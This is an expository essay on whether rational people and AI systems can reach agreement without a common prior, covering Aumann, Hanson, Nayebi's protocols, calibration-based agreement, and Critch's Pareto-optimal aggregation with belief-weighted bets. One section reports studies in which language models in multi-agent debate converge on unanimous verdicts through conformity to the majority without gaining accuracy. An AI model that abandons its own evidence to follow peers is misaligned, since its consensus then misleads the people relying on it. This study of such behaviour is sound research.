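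### Should rational people share a prior?

The usual defence of a common prior is that people's beliefs should differ only when their information differs. This defence depends on what counts as information. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, allows it to include experience, upbringing and genetic makeup. If Alice is pessimistic about suppliers because her parents' business went bankrupt, her childhood counts as information that Bob lacks. This broad reading makes the defence harder to refute with examples of stubborn disagreement, because no two people have exactly the same history.

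This still doesn't explain why people with the same information would agree. One answer is that a mind is an empty shell before it learns anything, so at that point people have no reason to differ. Gilboa points out that this relies on the principle of insufficient reason, which treats things as equal when there is no reason to think them different. One could equally ask why people should not differ.

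Harsanyi went further and thought that rational criteria such as simplicity could pick out the right prior. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, accepts that this might work for a lottery but doubts that it works for social events, which depend on what people believe. To predict what Bob will do, Alice needs to know his prior. The criteria help her only if she already believes that he follows them too, and Bayesian reasoning doesn't require her to believe that.

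Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists readily accept that people have their own tastes but not that they have their own probabilities. Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice derives both from a single person's choices and gives no reason to treat them differently. According to Hédoin's summary of the survey, most defences of the common prior assumption are pragmatic. One is that a theorist who allowed different priors could explain anything, but this is also true of different tastes, which economists allow.

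In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) returns to Dekel and Gul's objection that, for people who never had an ex ante stage, priors are just a convenient notation for what they believe now. Gul adds that even if there was such a stage, Bayesian theory gives no reason why people's beliefs should have been the same then.

Aumann replied in the same year that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, because axiomatic arguments often depend on situations that never existed. He assumed that people with the same information have the same probabilities and that they update by conditioning, and he proved that they must then have a common prior. He added that there was no evidence, or even argument, that people could have commonly known but different priors. Hédoin finds the proof close to circular, since its first assumption is nearly the conclusion. He offers sports betting as an example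 of people who seem to disagree despite having the same information.

The equivalence with agreeable bets gives a partial answer to Gul. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, set out to characterise the assumption for cases with no earlier stage, and Feinberg found a characterisation that uses only posteriors. On this reading, Alice and Bob have a common prior just when their current beliefs allow no agreeable bet. Morris calls this good news, but the bad news he adds is that the no-trade theorem then reduces to the claim that people who cannot have common knowledge of a mutually attractive bet cannot have common knowledge of one. The theorem explains why people don't bet only if there is an independent reason to think they share a prior, such as a real time when they had the same information and the same estimates.

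The amount of trade on financial markets is evidence against the assumption of a common prior. Under that assumption, people need some reason to trade besides their beliefs, such as insurance or a need for cash, and Morris thinks people trade too much for such reasons to explain. Different priors need not explain all the rest, because Milgrom and Stokey's naive bettors share a prior and still bet when they don't think far enough about each other. Morris suggests dropping the common prior from models of finance but keeping the idea that it is rational to learn from other people's willingness to trade.

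### Where do priors come from?

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, starts instead from what a single person can consistently believe. If someone learned that an experiment on her brain had caused her conviction that fleas sing, it would seem irrational for her to keep it. Hanson asks what follows if people apply the same standard to the ordinary causes of their priors.

He imagines that each person has a *pre-prior*, which covers both ordinary events and how everyone got their priors. A person is pre-rational if her prior equals her pre-prior conditioned on everyone having received the priors they did. The argument does not assume that everyone has the same pre-prior.

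Suppose Alice and Bob are sister and brother, and her estimate of 0.9 differs from his of 0.1 only because she inherited a gene for pessimism and he inherited one for optimism. If Alice is pre-rational, she must believe that the supplier has a 90% chance of failing if she inherited the pessimism gene and a 10% chance if Bob did. If Bob is pre-rational, he must believe the reverse. But the supplier's finances don't depend on which customer inherited which gene, so the chance of failure must be the same in both cases, and it can't be both 90% and 10%. So neither of them can be pre-rational, keep their estimate and accept the usual account of how genes are inherited.

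More generally, Hanson proved that a pre-rational person must think that her prior would have been different only if the chances had been different. She must also think that once she knows her own prior, she can learn nothing more about the events from other people's priors. Pre-rational people with different priors must therefore disagree about where priors come from, each believing that the process worked better in their own case. Hanson argues that neither genetics nor what is known about how children pick up beliefs from adults supports such a view.

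This argument is more demanding than the empty shells one and harder to dismiss, because it relies on something most people believe about themselves, that their temperament was partly luck. But Alice learns only that something is wrong with her 0.9, not which number should replace it. Anyone persuaded by Gul can also object that a pre-prior describes another stage that never took place. Hanson himself calls these beliefs counterfactual, and allows people to use what they now know about genetics when working them out. The argument also doesn't apply if Alice and Bob disagree because of their experience, since Hanson counts differences in experience as differences in information.

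### Will shared evidence bring them together?

People who start with different priors might still end up agreeing after they see enough of the same evidence. Suppose that Alice puts the chance that the supplier will fail at 90% and Bob puts it at 10%. Both receive the same weekly report on the supplier, and both know that each report has a 2/3 chance of being right. A good report then halves the odds of failure, and a bad report doubles them. If the supplier is sound, about 20 of the first 30 reports will be good and 10 will be bad. The 10 extra good reports divide the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so Alice's estimate falls from 90% to 0.9% and Bob's from 10% to 0.01%.

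Their priors still matter a little. Alice's odds are still 81 times Bob's, as they were at the start, so an agreeable bet still exists. But it can now offer each of them an expected gain of less than 1% of the largest payment, compared with 80% before.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. If two people agree about which events have probability zero, their predictions of future evidence converge in the long run. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, accept this theorem but point out that people usually care about something other than future evidence. Alice and Bob could agree on what share of next year's reports will be bad but disagree about whether the supplier will fail, because they interpret bad reports differently.

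In the weekly example, Alice and Bob both knew that the reports were right 2/3 of the time. Acemoglu and colleagues remove this certainty. Suppose Alice is almost sure the reports are right about 70% of the time, and Bob is almost sure they are right about 80% of the time. Both assign a small probability to the reports being worthless, in which case any share of bad reports is equally likely. After many years, 70% of the reports have been bad. Alice concludes that the supplier is failing. Bob expected either 80% or 20% of the reports to be bad, so he concludes that they are worthless and returns to his prior.

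His reaction is less strange than it may seem. Acemoglu and colleagues compare it to finding traces of radioactive material in a country suspected of a secret weapons programme. Traces at three sites would look like proof, but traces in every building would suggest that the instruments were faulty.

In this model, Alice is nearly certain from the start that she will learn the truth and Bob will not, and Bob is nearly certain of the opposite. If their priors are 1/3 and 2/3, they end up at least 1/3 apart whatever share of the reports is bad. Even if both start at 1/2, each is almost certain that they will end up about 1/2 apart. This holds however small their doubts about the reports and however close their estimates of the reports' accuracy, as long as the narrow ranges they consider likely do not overlap.

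Acemoglu and colleagues proved that for every model in which people are certain how to read the evidence, there is a similar model with some version of this problem. But not every small doubt causes lasting disagreement. In their main example, the size of the disagreement depends on how quickly the probability people give an accuracy falls as it gets further from the one they expect. If the probability falls exponentially or faster, as in a normal distribution, a small doubt leads to only a small disagreement. If it falls more slowly, like a power of the distance, the disagreement can be large.

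So shared evidence works best when people agree about how to interpret it, which Milgrom and Stokey's third condition also requires. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether they do. Acemoglu and colleagues found that when the doubts are small, people's estimates come close together and stay close for a long time, because a limited number of reports only roughly shows the long-run share. The estimates may move apart again only when there is enough evidence to distinguish 70% from 80%.

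## Can people and AI systems reach agreement without a common prior?

Alice and Bob may not share a prior, and there is even less reason to think that either shares one with an AI assistant, whose expectations come from its training data. Researchers have proposed that the parties can still reach agreement, either by building a common prior as they talk or by relying on a record of how often each party's forecasts come true, without using priors.

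### Building a common prior by talking

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) considers N people and AI systems who must agree on M objectives. An objective is a function that gives each state a score between 0 and 1. It might be 1 if the supplier fails and 0 if it survives, or it might measure how well a plan protects customers' privacy. Each party estimates the score from their own prior and information. They agree on an objective if, for every pair of parties, the two estimates are within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ.

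Nayebi uses a version of Hellman's distance between priors to measure how far apart the parties start. The distance, written ν, is the smallest total change in both people's probabilities that would give them the same prior. If Alice puts the chance of failure at 0.9 and Bob puts it at 0.1, moving both to 0.5 changes each person's probabilities of failure and success by 0.4 each, so ν is 1.6. (This is twice the 0.8 in the previous section because the two scales differ.) If a person's posteriors fit several priors, the closest ones count, so ν is zero exactly when a common prior exists.

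The parties take the objectives one at a time and follow these steps:

1. Each party announces their current estimate. The others rule out the states in which that party would have announced something else.
2. They check whether any single prior would produce everyone's current posteriors.
3. If there is none, they go back to step 1. If there is one, they all adopt it.
4. They continue with Aaronson's protocol for people who share a prior.

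The new prior fits everyone's current posteriors, so adopting it doesn't change what anyone believes. In the nine-state example, suppose Alice's prior is still equal across all states, but Bob's makes state 4 twice as likely as any other. In state 1, his posterior is then 3/5 instead of 1/2. A prior that gives 1/15 to each of states 1 to 3 and 2/15 to each of the others would produce all of Alice's and Bob's posteriors. They can adopt it at once, and their conversation ends with both at 1/3, as before.

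Nayebi's upper bound is of order MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of states. The first term bounds the messages needed to find a common prior, and the second bounds those needed to agree afterwards. The first term grows with D because a partition of D states can become finer at most D − 1 times. There are N partitions for each objective, and Nayebi argues that order N messages are enough to make one of them finer. For two parties and one objective, the total is of order D + 1/(ε²δ²). Aaronson's bound for people who start with a common prior does not depend on D, which can be enormous, since thirty yes-or-no facts about a supplier give more than a billion states.

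But the argument has a gap. Suppose Alice and Bob have read the same report and know that neither has seen anything else, but Alice puts the chance of failure at 0.9 and Bob puts it at 0.1. Nothing they say can rule out a state, because neither knows anything that the other doesn't. No single prior fits both estimates, so step 2 fails every time and they repeat 0.9 and 0.1 forever. Nayebi's proof relies on the claim that parties who still disagree will soon surprise one another. This is true of parties who share a prior, but parties with different priors can keep disagreeing without any surprise. The protocol can therefore work only if the parties' combined evidence distinguishes between any states whose relative likelihood they dispute. The evidence does this in the nine-state case, because Alice can tell state 4 from states 1 to 3.

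The framework still assumes that everyone's information partitions are common knowledge. Bob can't rule out states in step 1 unless he knows what Alice would have announced in each of them. In an earlier version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) defends this assumption with Aumann's argument that a full description of a state includes what everyone knows in it. Dekel and Gul's objection applies here too, because the argument gives an assistant no method for working out what Bob would have seen in the order book if things had been different.

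### What agreement costs

In some cases, the parties have to communicate a lot whatever they do. The table gives Nayebi's lower bounds for the hardest cases, up to a constant factor.

| Conversations covered | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| All | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Those that leave the parties' beliefs closer together than their priors were | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Those that first build a common prior, and in which each bit changes the likelihoods by at most a fixed factor | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) |

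The upper bound counts messages instead of bits, but it stays the same if each message is only "high", "medium" or "low", which takes two bits. The two bounds therefore depend on D in the same way for the conversations in the last row.

Nayebi concludes that nobody can align an AI system with all human values at once, and that people should settle on a short list of objectives. The bounds support this only in part. The work needed to reach agreement unsurprisingly grows with the number of objectives, M, since each objective may be an unrelated question. And a lower bound for the hardest cases does not show that Alice and Bob's case is hard.

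Agreement may take far more computation when the parties have limited computing power. In Nayebi's example, two parties have one objective and a common prior, and ε and δ both equal 1/2. For the parties to pass as ideal Bayesians by a similarly loose standard, the upper bound on the number of basic operations has about 19 trillion digits. That bound applies to one procedure, and a better one could need far fewer operations. Another of Nayebi's results is more worrying in practice. If two parties' priors differ only about a very rare state, any procedure of this type may have to draw on the order of 1/ν random samples before the parties exchange any messages. An assistant and its principals could therefore easily overlook a disagreement about a one-in-a-million disaster.

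### Calibration instead of a common prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* does without priors. Suppose Alice and the assistant estimate how likely each of the firm's deliveries is to arrive late. Alice has spoken to the driver, and the assistant has the shipping records. For each delivery, they take turns announcing a probability until their numbers are within ε of each other, and later both learn whether the delivery was late.

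Forecasts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. The paper requires a stronger condition called conversation calibration, in which the probabilities must match the frequencies separately for each combination of what the other party has just said and what the forecaster answers. For example, of all the deliveries for which Alice said 30% in round 2 and the assistant answered 50% in round 3, half must be late. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every round, and for Alice's answers as well as the assistant's.

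This condition limits how long the parties can keep disagreeing. If half of those deliveries were late, Alice's 0.3 has an average squared error of 0.29 and the assistant's 0.5 has one of 0.25. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between 0.3 and 0.5. In general, if the parties are more than ε apart on more than a fraction δ of cases, the average squared error falls by more than δε² in that round. The average squared error is always between 0 and 1, so this can happen at most 1/(ε²δ) times. The parties therefore agree to within ε on all but a fraction δ of cases within 1/(ε²δ) rounds, provided they have seen enough cases for small calibration errors not to matter.

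The bound is the same as Aaronson's, and the proof is similar but uses observed frequencies instead of a common prior. The two parties' forecasts converge because both must match the same outcomes. Neither party has to know the other's prior or information partition. Bayesians who share a correct prior automatically meet the requirement to match outcomes, so it is strictly weaker than the traditional assumptions.

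The bound of 1/(εδ) for people who exchange only recommended actions holds under a similar condition. When ε and δ are both 0.1, this bound is 100 rounds instead of 1,000. The proof tracks how much good the recommended action does, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the assistant overrules Alice because it expects another action to do better by more than ε. If the assistant is calibrated, the average gain in such cases is more than ε, instead of ε².

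With n parties, one can act as a hub. If the hub and each other party are calibrated towards one another, 2n/(ε²δ) rounds are enough to reach agreement. A shared assistant could be the hub for its principals.

The assumptions that replace the common prior are demanding in other ways, because the parties need many cases and must observe the outcomes. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* includes an efficient method that makes any forecasting model conversation-calibrated, whoever the other party is, but the guarantee needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases. That is 262,144 when ε and δ are both 1/4. A firm might accumulate that many deliveries, but its main supplier will fail only once, if at all. Even with a long record, the guarantee covers most cases, not any particular one. The method also can't make Alice calibrated, and the analysis assumes that both parties report in good faith.

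Agreement reached in this way can still leave evidence unused, as it did for the people who each tossed a coin and agreed on 1/2. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, require more of each party. Among cases with the same last two messages, a party's forecasts must be at least as accurate as the best simple rule that uses only that party's own evidence. The designer chooses which rules count as simple, but the choice must ensure that whenever a rule using both parties' evidence beats a constant guess, some rule using only one party's evidence also beats that guess, at least slightly.

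Under this condition, the final forecasts are on average about as accurate as the best simple rule that uses everyone's evidence, although the parties exchange only forecasts. Weighted sums of the evidence meet the condition. The result does not help with the two coins, because no weighted sum of the coins predicts a match better than guessing 1/2. Collina and colleagues also show that the back-and-forth is necessary. In one example, the best forecasts are all weighted sums, but no way of combining the parties' opening forecasts is as accurate as pooling their evidence.

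### Should the parties exchange recommendations or probabilities?

Recommendations lead to agreement sooner, but they can do so by leaving things out. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, demonstrate this with a puzzle in which each piece of evidence matters only in combination with the earlier ones. In a version with three pieces, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are fair coin tosses worth +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third and Bob sees the second. They must decide whether to renew a contract, and the probability that renewing is right is

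1/2 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose the tosses are +1, −1 and +1. The probability is then 0.45, so they should not renew.

| Speaker | If they exchange probabilities | If they exchange recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70 | Renew |
| Bob | 0.55 | Renew |
| Alice | 0.45 | Renew |

Alice doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms average to zero for her and she starts at 0.70. Bob can tell from this number that b₁ is +1, and he takes off 0.15 for his own toss. Alice works out b₂ from his 0.55 and takes off another 0.10. But if Bob says only "renew", she learns nothing, because he would have said it whether his probability was 0.55 or 0.85. She stays at 0.70 and they keep recommending renewal forever, which leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

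Shi and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of tosses. If every possible history leads to a different number, each probability message adds one more toss until the parties have used all the evidence. Recommendations never convey more than the first toss, provided it outweighs the second.

The numbers have to be accurate for this to work. Suppose Bob is swayed by hearing Alice's 0.70, so he says 0.73 when he should say 0.55, and 0.91 when he should say 0.85. Alice expects either 0.55 or 0.85, so when she hears 0.73, she takes it for 0.85, which is closer, and gets his toss wrong. A program can correct this using a record of past cases. In the cases where Bob said 0.73 after Alice said 0.70, renewing was right 55% of the time, so the program can replace his 0.73 with 0.55 before passing it on. It has to take Alice's message into account because the size of Bob's error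 depends on it.

Shi and colleagues then tested language models on mazes. Two copies of a model each saw a different half of the cells in a six-by-six grid. The copies exchanged messages for four rounds before every move, and a single wrong move ended the attempt. The experiment used four OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4), with ten attempts at each of 30 mazes.

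Three of the four models did no better when asked to state probabilities than when they exchanged only moves, and GPT-4.1-mini improved slightly. Shi and colleagues then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities based on the previous message. After four rounds, each model's average success rate was at least twice as high as with uncorrected probabilities.

Part of this gain had little to do with sharing evidence. The mazes ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with even odds on down and right helped GPT-5.4-nano about as much as the trained correction did. For GPT-5, the trained correction helped slightly more. The success rates also remained far below those of small models trained on mazes.

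Passing on their full responses instead of just probabilities did not help GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano either, and they solved almost no mazes that way. GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole maze, so the difficulty lay in combining two partial views.

### Language models that agree too easily

Language models that discuss a question usually end up agreeing. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven companies judged whether computer programs were correct, first independently and then in three rounds of debate. In each round, every model saw the other six verdicts with short extracts of the reasoning before judging again. On the 291 programs for which all the models gave readable answers throughout, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate. The accuracy of the majority verdict barely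 changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%.

Shu repeated the first round of debate under other conditions to find out what caused the convergence. The table shows the results for 280 programs.

| What the models saw before judging again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First independent judgement | 43% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78% |
| Only a request to look again | 84% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 90% |
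| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 94% |

Unanimity rose by 51 percentage points in the full debate, and the reasons account for only about 4 of those points. Most of the rise happened even when the models saw nothing from one another.

It is harder to tell how much of the rest was conformity. Shu reports that 96% of the changes in the real debate went towards the majority the model had seen. But the majority was usually right, so models that were correcting their own mistakes would have moved the same way. With random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes still followed the majority shown. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", and so about 99% of the clear majorities were for "correct". A model that only became more lenient on a second look would also have seemed to follow them.

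Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separate the effect of reconsidering an answer from the effect of seeing other answers. They gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o and looked at the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider alone, the copies changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, 29.3% changed to another copy's answer when the copies saw one another's answers without reasons. Some of these changes were probably chance, since 581 answers changed when the copies reconsidered alone but stayed the same when they saw the others' answers.

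In a further experiment, Hao and colleagues showed a copy four answers from supposed peers and varied how many were correct. The copy was right 5.6% of the time when none was correct, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. A lone correct answer had little effect against three wrong ones. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found a similar pattern in logic puzzles about characters who may lie, where pressure from the majority made agents less likely to correct mistakes independently.

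Following others can correct errors as well as introduce them. In the main experiment by Hao and colleagues, 960 answers changed to match a peer's. Of these, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 went from right to wrong, and 316 were wrong before and after. But majority votes were no more accurate after a full debate than after each copy had reconsidered alone. They were right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions in both cases, and the debate used 57% more text.

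Unanimity after a debate like this is weak evidence that the answer is right. It would be strong evidence only if groups were much less likely to agree when they were wrong than when they were right. By the end of Shu's debate, the models were unanimous on 289 of the 291 programs, including all 22 that they got wrong, so knowing that a verdict was unanimous would have been almost no help in deciding whether to trust it.

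The earlier disagreement had been more useful, though how much more depends on which programs are counted. Among the 291, independent verdicts were right 91% of the time when the models split and 93% when they were unanimous. But Shu had to leave out many of the hardest programs because some models gave unreadable answers. Across all 600 programs in the original set, the first verdict was right 65% of the time when the vote was four to three and 85.5% otherwise.

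The agreement theorems do not make this kind of consensus more trustworthy. In those theorems, people revise their estimates after hearing someone else's because it reflects evidence they have not seen. But Shu's models all saw the same program, and the copies of GPT-4o all saw the same question. Four copies of one model may also make the same mistake for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four people who investigated separately. Conversation calibration would guard against some of this, because a calibrated forecaster who received random verdicts would learn from the outcomes to ignore them. An assistant that consults several models should therefore record their independent answers before letting them confer.

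### Agreeing on the facts and wanting different things

All these methods assume the parties are trying to answer the same question. Nayebi's parties estimate the same objectives, the recommendations in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* serve a single known set of preferences, and both players in a maze want to reach the exit.

Suppose Alice and Bob run separate departments and now agree that the supplier has a 1/3 chance of failing. Switching would cost Alice's department $30,000. A failure would cost Bob's department $120,000, so staying costs him $40,000 on average. Alice wants to stay and Bob wants to switch, although they agree about every relevant fact. They could treat Alice's interests as one of Nayebi's objectives and Bob's as another. At best, the protocol would then bring them to agree on how well each action serves each of them, but it would not determine how the assistant should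 weigh Alice's interests against Bob's.

The conflict can also undermine the agreement on the facts. If the assistant will switch suppliers whenever the agreed probability is high enough, Bob has a reason to overstate his estimate, but the guarantees for these conversations depend on honest messages.

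## What should an AI do for people who openly hold different beliefs?

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that when people agree about the facts but want different things, any reasonable compromise uses a weighted sum of their utility functions. The theorem assumes that each person ranks options by expected utility, which is the average of how much they value the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. For the compromise to count as reasonable, an AI acting for them must also rank options by expected utility, and it must be indifferent between two options whenever all of them are.

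In the dispute over the supplier, switching would cost Alice's department $30,000, and staying would cost Bob's department $40,000 on average. If both departments care only about average costs, the assistant should switch if Alice's weight is below 4/7 (about 57%) and stay if it is above. The theorem does not determine the weights.

It also applies only if everyone agrees on how likely each option is to lead to each outcome. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) calls this requirement "rather restrictive", because people who all want peace and prosperity can still disagree about how to get them.

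### A bet on the colour of a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses a cake to show what goes wrong when beliefs differ. A robot can split the cake evenly between Alice and Bob or give all of it to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. All of this is common knowledge between them. The robot will see the cake before deciding.

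An even split is worth 20 to each of them. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each of them thinks they have a 0.9 probability of getting the cake, so each values this policy at 0.9 × 30 = 27.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities cannot carry out this policy. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving the cake to Alice scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20.

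| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives the cake to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits it | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives the cake to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The colour does not affect any of the scores, so the robot does the same thing with a red cake as with a green one unless r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3. Two of the actions then tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But even then one person can expect no more than 20, so at least one of them would prefer the bet whatever the weights.

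### How the weights shift

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a Pareto optimal policy looks like when beliefs differ. The derivation has three steps.

1. The robot can pick a policy at random before it starts, so if two pairs of expected utilities are achievable, any weighted average of them is too. The achievable pairs therefore form a convex set, and a Pareto optimal policy lies on its outer edge, where a straight line can touch the set. This means that the policy maximises a weighted sum of Alice's expected utility, calculated from her beliefs, and Bob's, calculated from his.
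2. Alice's expected utility can be broken down by what the robot might observe. It is the sum, over all possible observations, of the probability she gives to the observation times the utility she would expect after it. The same is true of Bob's.
3. The robot can choose a separate action for each observation. To maximise the whole sum, it must maximise the part that belongs to the observation it actually makes.

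After an observation o, the robot should therefore maximise

w₁ × P₁(o) × (Alice's expected utility given o) + w₂ × P₂(o) × (Bob's expected utility given o),

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights and P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to o. The robot uses each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person, and it multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what it has observed. After a series of observations, it uses the probability they gave to the whole series, given its own actions. Conversely, any policy that follows this rule with positive starting weights is Pareto optimal. (Critch also allows a weight of zero, which requires a looser definition of Pareto optimal, under which no other policy is better for everyone.) The same rule holds for more than two people.

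Suppose the starting weights are equal and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving the cake to Alice now scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets it. If the cake is green, Bob gets it. Any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same bet.

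A milder disagreement would not have led to a bet. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, each would value the bet at only 18. If their weights started equal, Alice's would rise to only 0.6 after a red cake, and the robot would still split it. If Alice and Bob gave red the same probability, the ratio of their weights would never change, and the rule would be the same as Harsanyi's.

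The weights follow Bayes' rule, as if the robot were unsure whether it was in a world where Alice is right about the facts and only her wishes matter, or one where Bob is right and only his wishes matter. Critch calls this hidden fact a fiction, but suggests that someone who reasoned this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

The shifts can be very large. Suppose Alice thinks each of the firm's deliveries has a 60% chance of being late, and Bob thinks the chance is 40%. Each late delivery multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 1.5, and each on-time delivery divides it by 1.5. Once the assistant has seen ten more late deliveries than on-time ones, the ratio is 58 times its starting value. The new weights apply to everything the assistant does from then on, including matters unrelated to deliveries.

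### Where common knowledge comes in

Critch assumes that the two people have common knowledge of the policy they choose and of "one another's posterior". Critch calls the assumption about beliefs "critical". People learn from each other while they bargain, so Alice may become less sure of red when she hears how sure Bob is of green. Common knowledge of their beliefs means this process has finished and neither wants to change their mind further. Critch adds in a footnote that it is enough for them to have reached a "persistent disagreement" that the machine cannot resolve.

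The three steps work for any two sets of probabilities without this assumption, but it is needed to justify treating those probabilities as Alice's and Bob's final opinions. If Bob is confident because he glimpsed the cake, for example, Alice would do better to ask what he saw than to bet against him.

Aumann's theorem implies that people who meet this assumption can disagree only if they have different priors or are unsure whether the other person reasons correctly. Critch's result therefore goes beyond Harsanyi's only in those cases.

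Even then, it narrows the options less than one might hope. A robot that always gives Alice the whole cake is also Pareto optimal. Bob would reject such a robot because he could get more by walking away, an option that Critch notes the theorem does not take into account. The assistant would also have to find out what people believe and want, and they might have reasons to misreport it.

### A robot on a frozen lake

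*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) turns the theorem into an algorithm. It combines the two principals' views into a single decision problem where the hidden fact is whose view is correct. The robot's probability that a principal's view is correct is that principal's current weight. An existing method, point-based value iteration, then finds a good policy by working out the best plans for a sample of 331 possible weights.

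The test uses a small grid that represents a frozen lake, where a robot acts for two principals, Alice and Bob. Alice wants the robot to reach one goal and believes that its moves always succeed. Bob wants it to reach a different goal and believes that each move has a 20% chance of sending it to the wrong square.

In the first run, every move succeeded. The robot set off towards Bob's goal, but each success multiplied Bob's weight relative to Alice's by 0.8. After eight successes, this ratio had fallen to 17% of its starting value, and the robot turned towards Alice's goal. In the second run, moves could fail, and the first one did. Alice had given failure zero probability, so her weight fell to zero and the robot went to Bob's goal. No later observation could have restored her influence, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. People who use such a system should therefore be very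 careful about assigning any event zero probability.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each step of the run, by simulating the rest of the journey 100 times based on that principal's beliefs. Bob's expected reward stayed high until the robot turned away from his goal, then fell sharply. Alice's collapsed after the first move. Both had been happy with the policy at the start, but the loser could now be tempted to end the arrangement, which the theorem assumes nobody can do.

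The experiment confirms that the program does what the theorem requires, but it used a toy grid and simulated principals, so it gives little evidence about whether people would accept the result. One reviewer doubted that they would, in comments that the conference NeurIPS (2018) published alongside the paper. People often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto optimal one that favours somebody else, and they may not be able to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

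### Should the AI settle such bets?

Critch and Russell give a practical reason for an AI to settle bets between the people it serves. People decide whether to share an AI before it exists, and at that point each expects to do better if it settles their bets. If a shared system looks unattractive, they may each get their own instead. For two nations, this could mean an arms race in which both have less time to make their systems safe.

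But the bet looks much worse under any single belief. If red has probability q, Alice can expect 30q from the bet and Bob can expect 30(1 − q). These add up to 30, while an even split gives them 40 in total. For the bet to be better for both, q would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/3. Any estimate of q that an assistant has therefore implies that at least one of them is making a mistake.

Gilboa and colleagues illustrate this with a duel. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight, though either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so each expects at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel and prefers it to not fighting. If the Pareto condition applies to every unanimous preference, society should also prefer the duel.

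The gentlemen agree to the duel because they want opposite outcomes and hold opposite beliefs, and the two disagreements cancel out. The economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that such agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, not that society must prevent it.

### Why one set of beliefs cannot satisfy everyone

The assistant could instead form one estimate of the facts and maximise a fixed weighted sum of utilities. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979, and Mongin showed in a more general setting in 1995, that such an assistant cannot always respect unanimous preferences. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, summarises Mongin's result as saying that an assistant that always respects them must have the same preferences as one of the people, unless everyone has the same beliefs or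 the same utility function.

Suppose the assistant gives some weight to both Alice and Bob. It thinks a cake is red with probability 0.5, while Alice thinks the probability is 0.9. Alice wants to make a bet with a bookmaker that would gain her 1 unit of utility if the cake is red and lose her 3 if it is green. She expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and Bob doesn't mind either way. But the assistant expects her to lose 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so it opposes the bet even though Alice wants it and nobody objects.

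If the assistant's probability were anything other than 0.9, some bet would lead to the same conflict. To avoid every such conflict with Alice, the assistant must either share her probability or give her no weight. The same is true for Bob and his probability of 0.1. It cannot share both probabilities, so it must give either Alice or Bob no weight.

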